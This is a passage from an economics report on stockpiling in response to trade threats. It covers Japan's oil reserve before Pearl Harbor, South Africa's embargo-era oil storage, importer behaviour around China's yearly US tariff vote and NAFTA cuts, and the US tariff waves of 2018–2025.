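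The January estimate of 70 million barrels is harder to accept. For the stock to fall to 50 million by September, Japan would have had to import very little oil in the seven months before the freeze, when it was buying as much as it could. Either the January estimate is too high or it includes stocks that later estimates leave out.

Rationing increased the time Japan's oil stock could last. In July 1941 the government banned petrol sales for private cars and taxis, and drivers converted vehicles to run on wood and charcoal. At the reduced consumption rate of 75,000 barrels a day, the stock of 43 million barrels would have lasted about 19 months, five more than at the 1937 rate.

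War would have the opposite effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Wolborsky puts the navy's use in 1941 at 1 million barrels a month. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, repeatedly told colleagues that the fleet was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, or about 2.1 million a month. At Nagano's rate, the navy alone would have emptied a reserve of 43 million barrels in 20 months, leaving nothing for the army, merchant ships or industry. Japanese leaders estimated that they could fight the United States for at most two years without oil from the Indies. An American wartime air plan, *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, estimated that Japan's stored oil would last at least a year and possibly somewhat longer.

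### Why a shrinking reserve set a deadline

Japan's leaders could have waited for most of those 22 months if they had meant to give in once the oil ran low. But to fight, they needed enough oil to conquer the Indies and keep fighting until the captured wells were producing and tankers could bring the oil home.

Suppose, for illustration, that Japanese planners wanted 36 million barrels in hand on the first day of a war. In September 1941 they had about 50 million and were using 2.3 million a month, so they would have had to attack within about six months. Each month of negotiation would also use up fuel the navy might need later.

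The War Ministry's economic mobilisation bureau had weighed this choice early in 1941, before the embargo. It predicted that Japan would face acute fuel shortages by the third year if it went to war that spring, but that if it stayed at peace and lost its trade with the United States and Britain, the shortage of liquid fuel would be fatal to the country. The bureau concluded that war was the better course, even though a war of more than two years would bring extreme hardship.

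On 29 July, four days after the freeze, Teiichi Suzuki, head of the government's planning board, reported that Japan would run out of resources if nothing changed and urged a final decision. On 6 September a conference before the emperor approved a plan to complete war preparations by about early October, and to decide on war then if diplomacy had failed. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, the armed forces' own account, says the planners fixed a date partly so that the war would begin with enough fuel oil in stock.

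Besides using up oil, delay gave the United States time to build up its forces in the Pacific, and forecasters warned of worse weather after early December. Wolborsky reports that military leaders wanted an early deadline because of the American build-up and because they expected the fuel stock to be severely depleted by mid-1942, even if civilians used none. The government let the October date slip, replaced the prime minister and kept negotiating. On 1 December it decided on war, and on 7 December it attacked Pearl Harbor.

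The historian Herbert Feis concluded that "the oil gauge influenced the time of decision". The falling stock forced Japan's leaders to choose by a certain date, but it did not make them choose war. Japan could have had American oil again if it had withdrawn from China. The army would not accept withdrawal because it expected to lose its standing and political power.

The plan worked at first. Japan captured the oilfields of the Indies within two months of invading and by the end of 1943 had restored crude production to 76 per cent of its 1940 level, according to Wolborsky. But the oil still had to cross thousands of kilometres of sea. As American submarines sank the tankers, shipments to Japan fell from 1.75 million barrels a month in August 1943 to 300,000 in October 1944, according to Financial History (2020), and had stopped by April 1945.

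### Did fear of sanctions lead to conquest?

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of sanctions between the world wars helped cause the aggression it was meant to prevent. His argument starts with the Allied blockade of Germany and Austria-Hungary in the First World War, which caused 300,000 to 400,000 civilian deaths, according to a review of the book published by the CIA. Survivors on both sides came to see economic isolation as a deadly weapon. The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, made sanctions its first response to aggression.

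In Mulder's account, the threat restrained small countries such as Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925. Larger powers with plans for expansion instead tried to make themselves harder to blockade. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* recounts that Nazi Germany adopted a national programme of "blockade-resilience" to reduce its need for imported raw materials. Italy prepared for shortages before it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and it continued the war after three-quarters of the world's states cut most of their trade with it.

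Stockpiling, making substitutes and buying from safer suppliers all have limits. A country can also become self-sufficient by conquering a neighbour that has the resources it lacks. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* summarises Mulder as saying that Italy, Germany and Japan all took this path. On this view, fear of sanctions influenced where and when these states attacked, and so contributed to a war that the sanctions were supposed to prevent.

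The argument fits Japan's decisions in 1941 well, but it fits the 1931 invasion of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, less well. Okazaki and Okubo show that the main European powers and the United States opposed sanctions over Manchuria, and that the Japanese government was relieved to learn this. Japan kept Manchuria and suffered little for it. Sanctions can hardly have driven Japan to invade, and a stronger threat of them might even have restrained it.

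The idea of self-sufficiency was also older than any real prospect of League sanctions against Japan. Middle-ranking army officers learned it from the First World War. One of them, Kanji Ishihara, who later helped plan the seizure of Manchuria, studied Germany's defeat while living there from 1923 to 1924. He concluded that Japan would need the resources of the Asian mainland to survive a blockade in a long war. Ishihara feared a blockade by an enemy in wartime, which Japan would have had to consider even if the League had never existed, though Mulder could reply that this was still fear of the economic weapon.

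Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 partly because its government thought a non-member would be less exposed to League sanctions. Its planning board later studied the sanctions on Italy to see what Japan might face.

A further objection is that causes other than the threat of sanctions pushed in the same direction. In 1933 Britain ended trade treaties between Japan and several British colonies to protect Lancashire's cotton industry. Okazaki and Okubo find that this slowed the recovery of Japan's textile industry and strengthened anti-British feeling. Japanese exporters who lost those markets had reason to want a closed Asian trading bloc even if they never considered sanctions. Mulder acknowledged the wider problem in an interview for the Hoover Institution, saying that the Great Depression gave Japan, Italy and Germany an opening that the more prosperous 1920s had not. Hitler had called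 for conquest in eastern Europe in *Mein Kampf* in the mid-1920s, before Germany faced any threat of sanctions over such a plan.

Mulder's evidence also comes mainly from the governments that designed sanctions. One chapter covers the fear of blockade in Germany, Italy and Japan, which is a narrow basis for judging how much that fear influenced their leaders compared with other motives.

Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japan's conquests led to sanctions and the sanctions led to further conquests. This explains the sequence better than fear of sanctions alone, because sanctions need not have caused the first conquest. Mulder's argument is strongest for the last conquest, that of the Indies. Japan already wanted the Indies by the summer of 1941, and the embargo turned this long-term aim into a plan with a date.

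### South Africa's reserve and its fuel from coal

South Africa had plenty of coal but almost no oil. Its government began storing crude oil in the 1960s, when opponents of apartheid were already calling for an embargo but suppliers were still selling freely. It put much of the oil in disused coal mines instead of building tanks for it.

In 1973 Arab oil exporters imposed an embargo on South Africa and several Western countries. The South African government (2013) traces its policy on strategic fuel stocks to the 1973–74 embargo, though the reserve was already about ten years old. The embargo led to a much bigger programme. During the 1970s the government built underground storage for crude oil at Saldanha Bay, on the west coast, according to Polity's *South Africa proposes compulsory fuel stocks to preempt crises* (2026).

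South Africa came through the first embargo fairly easily because Iran, then ruled by the Shah, did not join it and became the country's main supplier. The Iranian revolution ended those sales in 1979. After that, no major exporter would openly sell oil to South Africa, and most of its oil imports came through traders who concealed the destination and charged extra for the risk.

The government treated the size of the reserve as a state secret, so the best available figures are for storage capacity, which is only an upper limit on what it stored. TopAuto's *South Africa's new plan to avoid fuel shortages* puts the capacity at Saldanha Bay at 45 million barrels, slightly more than Japan's entire stock at the end of 1941. Full tanks there would cover about two and a half months of South Africa's present consumption, and would have lasted longer in the 1980s, when the country used less. The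 coal mines held additional oil.

The cost is also uncertain, but it was high. In 1986 President P. W. Botha said that South Africa had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it would have in normal conditions. That is about 2 billion rand a year. The sum reflects the cost of the embargo more than the cost of the reserve, and Botha had a political reason to emphasize the burden.

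Fuel made from coal covered part of the gap. Sasol, a state-founded company, opened its first plant in the 1950s and two much larger ones in the early 1980s. The plants turn coal into gas and then turn the gas into petrol and diesel. According to the South African Reserve Bank's *Running empty*, South Africa can now make 150,000 barrels a day from coal. That is a quarter of the roughly 601,000 barrels a day the country used in 2022. The share was probably larger in the 1980s, because total consumption was lower.

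Domestic production and continued imports both make a reserve last longer, because the stock has to cover only what is missing:

months of cover = stock / (monthly use − monthly domestic production − monthly imports that continue)

Suppose a country uses 100 units of oil a month and has 600 in storage. If all other supply stops, the stock lasts 6 months. If coal provides 25 units a month, the stock lasts 8 months. If the country can also still import 50 units a month, it draws only 25 a month from storage, and the stock lasts 24 months. An embargo that lets some oil through can therefore fail even against a reserve that looks small compared with the country's total consumption.

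The United Nations ended the oil embargo in 1993, as South Africa prepared for its first election open to all races. South Africa kept its reserve, but in 2015 the state fund that managed it illegally sold the whole stock, by then 10.3 million barrels, to oil traders at very low prices. A court returned the oil to the fund in 2020, according to The Conversation's *Oil refinery closures, cleaner fuels and security of supply in South Africa*. The article also points out that a strategic stock ties up money that a country with urgent social needs could spend elsewhere. Even so, in July 2026 the government proposed a new reserve to protect against shocks to the world market, according to Semafor's *South Africa plans major fuel stockpile to buffer against energy shocks* (2026). It would hold up to 81 days of national consumption.

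### What the reserves bought

Japan's oil reserve let it negotiate for about four months after the embargo and then fuelled its opening campaigns. With only a few weeks of oil in storage, Japan would have had to give way or attack almost at once, with fewer preparations and little fuel in reserve if the captured wells were slow to restart. The reserve made a war possible, but Japan had nothing to replace American oil in peacetime, since its synthetic fuel plants had failed and the Dutch would not sell it enough. The extra time was therefore useful mainly for preparing to take the oil by force.

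South Africa's reserve, by contrast, protected it against interruptions in supply during the years Sasol took to build large plants that made fuel from coal. Once the plants were running, the country needed less imported oil, so the same reserve would last longer if imports stopped.

The embargo on Japan was also harder to evade. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands controlled nearly all the oil that Japan could buy, and their navies could stop ships. The United Nations recommended an oil embargo on South Africa but never made it binding, and many traders were willing to evade it for a price. With a similar reserve but no coal-to-oil plants or secret suppliers, South Africa would have run out of oil within a few years at most.

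Japan's rushed stockpiling also alarmed American officials, strengthened the case for restrictions and revealed its military plans. In 1940 it ordered large quantities of fuel in portable metal containers for delivery to ports on the south China coast, from which it could advance southward. South Africa began storing oil years before any major supplier cut it off, so it had less need to buy in a conspicuous rush.

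It is harder to say whether either reserve changed the final outcome. Japan lost the war, and the Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan's economy could support only a short or limited war. The reserve therefore affected when the war began and how well Japan fought at first more than it affected how the war ended. A five-year reserve might have removed the pressure to attack in 1941, or it might have encouraged Japan's leaders to fight longer.

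In South Africa, the reserve, the coal plants and the covert purchases kept the oil embargo from stopping the economy. Apartheid still ended, under pressure from protest at home, financial sanctions and the cost of maintaining it, including the higher price of oil. The reserve may have delayed the end of apartheid by sparing the government an acute fuel crisis in 1973 or 1979, but nobody can measure the delay because the other pressures were growing at the same time.

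## The yearly vote on China's US tariff status, 1990 to 2001

Japan's leaders left some record of how likely they thought an oil embargo was. Importers rarely record such estimates, but economists can sometimes infer them from the importers' orders. The 1990s are a good period to study because the United States decided every summer whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods. Importers knew roughly when the decision would come and how much each tariff would rise if it went against China, but they did not know how likely that was.

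### A threat with a fixed date and a known size

The Trade Act of 1974 set conditions for giving a non-market economy such as China the low tariffs that the United States charges most countries. One condition concerned freedom of emigration, and the president had to renew China's waiver from it each year. Without the waiver, Chinese goods would have faced the rates in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which were on average ten times as high.

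Renewal was routine until 1989. After the events in Tiananmen Square that year, members of Congress began to treat revocation as a way to punish China. The House of Representatives passed bills to revoke the status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but they failed in the Senate.

Each year the president renewed the waiver just before it expired on 3 July, and Congress had 60 days to overturn the renewal. Congress usually voted in late July or early August, so by the end of August importers could count on normal tariffs until the following July. The exception was 1992, when the dispute lasted until October. The yearly decisions ended when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

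The possible tariff increase differed widely between products. It was about 31 percentage points for the median product, less than 5 for a tenth of products and more than 60 for another tenth. All of these increases depended on the same vote, so any difference in how importers treated the products is likely to come from the size of the increase they faced.

### The rise before the vote and the fall after it

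Alessandria and colleagues used monthly customs data from 1991 to 2007 for 1,812 product categories, which made up 86 per cent of China's exports to the United States in 2001. For each month, they compared average imports over the three months ending that month with the average over the three months ending five months earlier. For June, they compared April to June with the previous November to January. Averaging smooths out the large, infrequent orders described earlier.

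They then measured how much faster imports grew for products facing a larger possible tariff increase. Besides making the comparisons with other countries' trade described earlier, they checked whether the pattern continued after 2000, when the threat had gone. A seasonal habit unrelated to the vote should have continued.

For the median product, imports from April to June were about 8 per cent higher than in the preceding winter, beyond the normal seasonal change. By December, imports were about 8 per cent lower than in early summer. Congress had renewed the status, no tariff had changed, and importers were using up the extra stock they had bought.

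Alessandria and colleagues describe the peak-to-trough swing as 62 per cent of the possible tariff change because the gap between their highest and lowest monthly estimates is 0.62. The figure is easy to misread because it combines growth from the winter low with the fall from the summer high, which counts much of the same movement twice. When the researchers instead used each month's share of the year's imports, again averaged over three months, the swing was 37 per cent of the possible change. The 62 per cent estimate also has a wide margin of error, from roughly 33 to 91 per cent.

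### Why storable goods rose and fell more

A small expected duty justifies only a small stockpile. The estimates below imply an expected duty of about 1 per cent of the price for the median product. At that level, under the break-even rule, an importer whose stock loses 1 per cent of its value a month should buy up to a month's supply early. If the stock loses 4.5 per cent a month, the limit is about a week's supply.

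Nobody publishes storage costs for 1,812 products, so the researchers used a proxy: the number of months in a year in which a typical importer bought the product. Goods that arrive rarely must usually sit in a warehouse between deliveries. The researchers calculated this number from US imports from countries other than China, so that the threat to China's tariff status could not affect it.

The swing was 0.72 for products that importers bought in about 2.4 months of the year and 0.34 for those bought in about 4.5 months. The difference supports stockpiling as the explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a surge in demand that happened to come each spring would be larger for goods that keep well. How often importers buy a product is an imperfect measure of how easily it can be stored, though, because firms also order rarely when each shipment has a high fixed cost, even if the product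 is expensive to store.

### From orders to a probability

When the threat is small, importers respond mainly to the expected tariff, which is the probability p multiplied by the possible increase t. Researchers know t from the tariff schedules. If they can tell from the orders what tariff importers expected, they can find the probability:

p = expected tariff / possible tariff increase

If importers of a product facing a 31-point increase behave as though they expect a tariff of 1 per cent, they put the probability at about 3.2 per cent. The difficulty is in translating a rise in orders into an expected tariff, and for this the researchers used the ordering model described earlier. They proceeded in five steps:

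1. They gave each product a rate at which its stock loses value and a fixed cost per order, chosen so that simulated firms imported it about as often as real firms did.
2. They gave each product its actual possible tariff increase and assumed one probability for all products.
3. They simulated the year before the decision for 300 randomly drawn products, and then let the simulated Congress renew the status.
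4. They measured the swing in the simulated imports in the same way as in the customs data.
5. They changed the probability and the ordering costs until the average swing reached 0.62 and storable products responded more strongly by about the right amount.

The estimated probability is 3.22 per cent a year. Doubling the swing roughly doubles the estimate, so any error in measuring the swing changes the estimate roughly in proportion. The estimate falls to 1.5 per cent if all products cost the same to store and differ only in their ordering costs, and rises to 3.6 per cent if they differ in neither cost. Across all their checks, the researchers found probabilities between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent.

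Alessandria and colleagues estimated higher probabilities in earlier versions of the study: 5.5 per cent in June 2019 and 4.5 per cent in February 2021. Every version found that importers thought revocation unlikely, but the estimates are not reliable to the decimal place.

The researchers also estimated each year separately:

| Year | Swing as a share of the possible tariff change | Implied probability of non-renewal |
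|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.67 | 3.5% |
| 1991 | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| 1992 | 0.43 | 2.2% |
| 1993 | 0.95 | 4.9% |
| 1994 | 1.07 | 5.6% |
| 1995 | 1.32 | 6.9% |
| 1996 | 1.08 | 5.6% |
| 1997 | 0.69 | 3.6% |
| 1998 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 0.62 | 3.2% |

The high figures of the mid-1990s follow the election of Bill Clinton, who had campaigned on linking China's status to its human rights record. But the swings for 1991, 1992, 1998 and 1999 are too small to distinguish from zero. The results for 1991 and 1992 are a problem for the method because the House passed revocation bills in both years. The researchers suggest that voting dragged on for months, so importers had no single date to buy ahead of. In a December 2019 summary, Alessandria and colleagues had reported high probabilities for 1991 and 1992 and a peak of 11 per cent in 1994. Since the ranking of the years changed so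 much between versions, the yearly figures are weak evidence about how importers interpreted any particular political event.

The method also detects only what importers believe shortly before the vote. In one simulation, firms start the year expecting a 6 per cent chance of higher tariffs, then learn five months before the decision that tariffs will not rise. Their imports never increase, so a researcher would conclude that there had been no risk.

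The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão had earlier used firms' decisions to start exporting to estimate the yearly probability of China losing its status at about 13 per cent. At that rate, China would have had about a one in five chance of keeping its status through all eleven decisions, whereas the yearly estimates in the table imply about two in three. China did keep it, but that would be unsurprising under either estimate, so it doesn't show which is right.

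Part of the disagreement may come from what each method measures. Handley and Limão compared trade in 2000 and 2005, and much else changed in China between those years. Firms also look years ahead when deciding whether to enter a market, but only a few months ahead when timing an order. The expense of stockpiling also discourages entry. In the simulations, a 4.5 per cent chance of a 40 per cent tariff lasting one year costs a new importer about 2 per cent of a year's profit, and small firms lose more. If some firms stayed out for that reason, a method that leaves out stockpiling costs would give a higher estimate of the tariff's probability.

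### The expected tariff and the uncertainty around it

Economists often argue that uncertainty about tariffs reduces trade because firms put off commitments until they know more. Before the votes on China, however, the threat of higher tariffs increased trade. Both effects were present, and the researchers used a model to separate them.

They replaced the threat to each product with a small, certain tariff increase of the same expected value. For example, a product with a 3.22 per cent chance of a 31-point increase was given a certain increase of 1 point. The swing grew from 0.62 to 0.79, so uncertainty alone had reduced it by 0.17.

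This effect comes from the incentive to wait described earlier. A firm with six weeks of stock left shortly before the vote has nothing to gain by waiting if it knows that the tariff will rise. If the tariff will probably stay the same, the firm can wait for the result and will usually be able to place its next order at the normal time and price. In that case, only firms whose stock is already fairly low find it worth ordering at once.

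In another 80 simulations, the researchers varied the expected increase from 1 to 20 points, using several combinations of probability and size to produce each value. A 50 per cent chance of a 20-point increase and a 25 per cent chance of a 40-point increase both give an expected increase of 10 points, but firms stockpile more in the first case. The expected increase alone explained 85 per cent of the variation in early buying. Greater uncertainty reduced early buying, but its effect was about half as large as that of the expected increase when both were put on a common scale.

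Uncertainty matters more when the stakes are higher. Many more firms hold back when they face an even chance of an 80 per cent tariff than when a 40 per cent tariff is certain.

### Waiting for tariff cuts under NAFTA

Buyers who expect a lower tariff have an incentive to delay purchases instead. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect on 1 January 1994. It phased out American tariffs on about three-quarters of the Mexican goods that still faced them, over up to 15 years, with each cut taking effect on 1 January. The agreement listed the cuts product by product, so importers knew of 96 per cent of them at least a year ahead.

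Khan and Khederlarian examined American imports from Mexico in the 1990s. For each percentage point of an upcoming tariff cut, imports were 6 per cent lower in November and December than in the middle of the year, then 12 per cent higher in the first months of the new year than at the end of the old one. Goods whose tariffs were not being phased out showed no such pattern, and more storable goods accounted for most of the effect.

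Delaying an order costs an importer little, which helps explain a response as large as 6 per cent to a single point. An importer due to reorder in mid-December can save the whole point by waiting about two weeks, and it pays for less storage in the meantime. A firm that buys ahead of a tariff increase has to pay for more storage. A firm needs some stock before it can delay, because otherwise it risks running out.

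NAFTA also allows a rough check on the estimated probability that China would lose its tariff status. Importers changed their purchases of Mexican goods by 6 to 12 per cent for each percentage point of a nearly certain tariff change, and their purchases of Chinese goods by about 0.3 per cent for each point of a possible one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a probability of roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent, which is in line with the model. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two studies use different months and NAFTA cut tariffs, whereas China faced an increase.

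Besedes, Kohl and Lake (2020), in *Phase Out Tariffs, Phase In Trade?*, found that imports of goods with NAFTA tariff cuts grew with a delay that did not match the schedule of the cuts. This is compatible with research that links the timing of imports to the timing of the cuts, since moving an order from December to January has little effect on how fast imports grow over several years.

### How early and late buying distort the trade elasticity

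Suppose a firm uses 100 units a month, and a tariff cut that lowers its cost by 1 per cent on 1 January raises its use to 103. The true trade elasticity is −3. The firm also postpones importing 12 units from December to January, so it imports 1,188 units in the year before the cut and 1,248 in the year after. That is an increase of 5 per cent, so an analyst using yearly imports would report an elasticity of about −5. An analyst comparing December with January would see imports rise from 88 units to 115 and report about −31.

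Khan and Khederlarian corrected for this by estimating how much of the imported goods firms used. They assumed importers use a fixed fraction of the stock on hand each month, and inferred the fraction from how often firms imported each product. If a typical order covers four months, for example, the firm uses a quarter of its stock each month. Estimated use is much smoother than imports and, unlike imports, does not dip before the tariff cuts.

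With this correction, Khan and Khederlarian found that yearly import data overstate the short-run elasticity by 56 per cent. The long-run elasticity hardly changes, because a few weeks' delay no longer matters after several years. The long-run response is 2.3 times the short-run response when measured by imports and 3.4 times when measured by use. Buyers therefore adjust to lower tariffs more slowly than they appear to in the import data.

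Stockpiling before a tariff increase distorts the estimate in the same direction, as the report's first worked example showed. The size of the error depends on what buyers expected, as the votes on China illustrate. If Congress had revoked China's status in 1995, importers who had put the chance at 7 per cent would have held only a little extra stock, and most of the fall in imports would have been a real response to the tariff. Had they been certain of the increase, much of the initial fall would have come from importers using up their stock. *Dynamic Trade Elasticities* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports large differences in how trade responds to the same tariff change, depending on how the policy unfolds. An elasticity estimated from a surprise tariff is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a tariff that buyers have expected for a year.

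### From a small tariff risk to a ban

Congress never revoked China's status, so nobody can observe how long the stocks would have lasted under the higher tariffs or how far imports would have fallen. Britain's departure from the European Union offers a partial comparison. British trade with the EU rose before each of the two planned exit dates in 2019 and fell afterwards, although Britain postponed its exit both times. The rise and fall were much larger around the end of 2020, when the new trade barriers did take effect. American tariffs on Chinese goods eventually rose too, and *Trade war and peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studies the tariff risk in that trade from 2015 onwards.

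The evidence also covers only low expected tariffs, because an increase was unlikely. Even a product facing an increase of 60 percentage points had an expected tariff of only about 2 per cent. Within this range, doubling the expected tariff roughly doubles stockpiling. At higher expected tariffs, stockpiling levels off because uncertainty deters more firms, so scaling up the 1990s results to a large and likely tariff would overstate the amount of stockpiling.

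An equally unlikely ban can take a buyer far outside that range. The radio maker from earlier loses $200 of profit for every $10 chip it lacks, so a 3.2 per cent chance of losing the chip gives an expected loss of $6.40, or 64 per cent of the chip's price. With a holding cost of 2.5 per cent a month, the break-even rule would justify about 26 months of stock, compared with 10 months for a 25 per cent tariff that is certain to come. The firm's incentive to wait for news would reduce the 26 months, but the votes on China cannot show by how much.

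## US tariffs in 2018, 2019 and 2025: what importers did beforehand

In the 1990s American importers faced a small risk of a tariff increase that never came. The United States did raise tariffs in 2018 and 2019, on steel, aluminium and much of what it imported from China, and in 2025 on almost all its trading partners. Importers bought early both times. They could follow official investigations for about 11 months before the first tariffs of 2018. Before the 2025 tariffs, they had expected increases since the November 2024 election but did not know the rates.

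### The waves of 2018 and 2019

Carreras-Valle and Lee first used customs data for each wave of tariffs to compare imports of the affected goods with imports in the same month of 2016, and then with imports of goods that faced no tariff increase in either year.

| Goods | Tariff took effect | Rate | Imports in 2017 | Rise in imports beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium from Canada, Mexico and the EU | June 2018 | 25% and 10% | $22 billion | For 14 months, faster near the end |
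| China, List 1 (mainly machinery) | July 2018 | 25% | $33 billion | For about a year |
| China, List 2 (mainly chemicals) | August 2018 | 25% | $13 billion | For about six months |
| China, List 3 (mainly consumer products) | September 2018 | 10%, then 25% from May 2019 | $188 billion | For about seven months |
| China, List 4A (mainly clothing, footwear and televisions) | September 2019 | 15% | $99 billion | None clear, except in March 2018 |

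Importers twice rushed to bring in goods on List 3. The government planned to raise the tariff on these goods from 10 to 25 per cent in January 2019, and imports surged late in 2018 even though importers were already paying the 10 per cent. The government then postponed the increase until May, so importers who had hurried gained less than they expected.

Importers of List 4A goods had the longest warning, two years from the opening of the investigation, but stockpiled the least. Clothes and shoes go out of fashion, which makes them expensive to store. Importers may also have doubted until late that the government would put tariffs on such visible consumer goods.

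### Imports, inventories and suppliers in the year before a tariff

Carreras-Valle and Lee used their matched records of 5,776 listed importers to study which firms bought early and whether they kept the goods, which customs totals cannot show. For each firm, they found the first quarter in which tariffs on everything it had imported in the past year rose by an average of more than one percentage point. They then compared the firm's imports, inventories and number of suppliers with those of firms not facing an increase, from six quarters before that quarter to six quarters after.

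A "supplier" here means a product bought from a particular country. A firm that buys motors from China and Vietnam has two suppliers, and moving its Chinese orders from one factory to another doesn't change that number.

Imports began to rise about four quarters before the tariff and peaked in the last quarter before it, when they were 8.9 per cent higher than at unaffected firms. Inventories and the number of suppliers began to rise about a quarter later. By the last quarter before the tariff, inventories were 2.7 per cent higher and the number of suppliers was 5.7 per cent higher. After the tariff, imports and the number of suppliers fell sharply.

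Many firms had reason to prepare. In the third quarter of 2019, tariffs rose on only 3 per cent of product-country combinations, but this affected 40 per cent of the firms because those combinations included much of what American companies buy. Carreras-Valle and Lee found that 46 per cent of firms faced an increase over the whole period.

The evidence that imports rose is stronger than the evidence that inventories did. Among three groups of firms divided by sales, imports rose in all three, but inventories rose clearly only among the smallest firms. Large firms may have stockpiled too, but their accounts combine domestic and imported goods in one figure, which could hide a modest increase. The firm-level graphs also show margins of error of only one standard error, so the exact quarter in which each rise began is uncertain.

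### Why the rise began about a year ahead

The laws the president used require an official investigation before a tariff, so the opening of an investigation is the first formal sign that a tariff may come. The investigations opened 11 months, or roughly four quarters, before the first tariffs, so the early buying began at about the same time as the investigations.

The match is less close for later waves of tariffs. A firm that first faced a tariff under List 4A and followed the average pattern would have started stockpiling around September 2018, when List 3 took effect. It was more likely reacting to the earlier tariffs than to the investigation.

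It is also surprising that firms would buy a full year ahead, because at a holding cost of 2.5 per cent a month, storing a part for 12 months costs 30 per cent of its price, more than the 25 per cent tariff it avoids. But importers in 2017 did not know when a tariff would start. A firm that feared one could come at any time could keep an extra month or two of stock throughout the year, replacing what it used, and add more once the date was clear. Its imports would rise early, as it built up the first extra stock, even though no part stayed in the warehouse for long.

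### Buying more from China and adding suppliers elsewhere

Firms expecting a tariff on one country's goods can buy more from that country before the tariff takes effect, or they can switch to suppliers in other countries. Economists call changes in how much a firm buys from each supplier the intensive margin, and changes in which suppliers it uses the extensive margin.

Small direct-current motors from China were on List 1, but single-phase alternating-current motors were not. Carreras-Valle and Lee use this case to explain how they sorted purchases. A firm that imported the Chinese direct-current motors could buy more of them, buy the same motors from Vietnam, or switch to alternating-current motors from either country. Across all products, Carreras-Valle and Lee found that firms bought more of the threatened product from the threatened country and, to a lesser extent, from other countries,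 but did little switching to other products. A manufacturer can seldom use a different kind of motor in an existing machine without redesigning the machine, but the same motor from another country may fit.

Adding a country was a change for most firms, because in more than three-quarters of cases they had been importing a product from only one. In the half-year before the tariff, the typical new supplier in an unaffected country provided an amount equal to 15 per cent of the firm's previous imports of that product from all countries. The figure was below 2 per cent in a quarter of cases, which might be no more than samples, and above 115 per cent in another quarter.

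Some of these suppliers may not have been new. Firms order irregularly, so a country that supplied nothing for a year and then sent a large shipment counts as new even if the firm had bought from it before. Irregular ordering also makes it hard to identify which suppliers firms dropped after the tariff. The data end in 2019, too soon to tell whether a firm had left a Chinese supplier for good or was still using up its stock.

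### An expected tariff and a surprise one

The researchers built a model to explain why firms would stockpile and add suppliers at the same time. Buying from an additional country has a fixed cost, but it gives the firm one more price to choose from. A firm placing large orders anyway can spread the fixed cost over more units, so stockpiling makes extra suppliers worth having.

In the simulation, tariffs on Chinese goods rise by 15 percentage points, firms know this for certain about a year ahead, and orders take a quarter to arrive. In the last quarter before the tariff rises, imports are 30 per cent above normal and inventories are 19 per cent above normal. After the rise, firms draw on their stock and temporarily import less than they will in the long run. Inventories take three to four quarters to settle at their new level.

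Carreras-Valle and Lee ran the model again with firms that learn of the tariff only when it starts. In the first quarter of the tariff, output is 5.9 per cent higher with the warning than without it, and prices are 1.4 per cent lower. The warning delays the damage by up to a year, but in both versions output eventually settles 9.1 per cent below its level before the tariff and prices settle 2.4 per cent above theirs.

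The timing in these results is more believable than the amounts. The simulated rise in imports is more than three times the 8.9 per cent in the data, and a 9 per cent fall in output would be very large for a tariff that adds 3 per cent to the average cost of imports. The researchers attribute the large simulated stockpile to their assumption that firms make everything from imported inputs. The simulated firms' certainty about the tariff probably contributes too, because real importers could not be sure in 2017 that any tariff would come.

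Researchers disagree about how sure importers were that the 2018 tariffs were coming. In *Mind the Gap*, a Federal Reserve study, Eck, Hoang and colleagues (2026) call the tariffs "largely unanticipated", citing later work by Alessandria and colleagues. This can be consistent with a modest rise in imports, because importers who thought a tariff possible but unlikely would have bought some extra stock, but much less than if they had known it was coming.

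Data on American industries partly support the model. In industries where more firms faced a tariff, prices rose less beforehand and output grew less afterwards, as in the simulation. The model also predicted faster output growth beforehand and faster price rises afterwards. Both differences appear in the data, but they are small enough to be chance.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

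Suppose importers buy and use 100 units a quarter from one country, and a 10 per cent tariff eventually cuts their use to 80, so the true trade elasticity is −2. In the last quarter before the tariff, they buy 130 units and store 30. In the first quarter of the tariff, they use 80, taking 30 from storage and importing 50. After that, they import 80 a quarter.

| Starting point | End point | Change in imports | Apparent elasticity |
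|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter before the tariff (130) | First quarter of the tariff (50) | −62% | −6.2 |
| Last quarter before the tariff (130) | A year later (80) | −38% | −3.8 |
| Before anyone expected a tariff (100) | First quarter of the tariff (50) | −50% | −5.0 |
| Before anyone expected a tariff (100) | A year later (80) | −20% | −2.0 |

The rush inflates the starting point and the use of stored goods lowers the first figure afterwards. Only the last comparison avoids both errors.

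Carreras-Valle and Lee's model produces a similar pattern. If economists start from the period just before an expected tariff, as they commonly do, the elasticity appears to be −5.7 at first and −4.4 in the long run. Starting from before the investigation gives −3.8 and −2.4. For a surprise tariff, the elasticities are −2.7 and −2.4.

### The surge of early 2025

American imports of goods and services were $231 billion, or 23 per cent, higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, March 2025* (2025). The president had set 2 April as the date for announcing new tariffs. Imports then fell by 16.3 per cent in April, according to the same agencies' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, April 2025* (2025).

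| Imports | Change in March from February | Change in April from March |
|---|---|---|
| All goods | +$17.8 billion | −$68.7 billion |
| Medicines | +$20.9 billion | −$26.0 billion |
| Finished metal shapes | −$10.3 billion | −$16.9 billion |
| Passenger cars | +$2.1 billion | −$6.4 billion |

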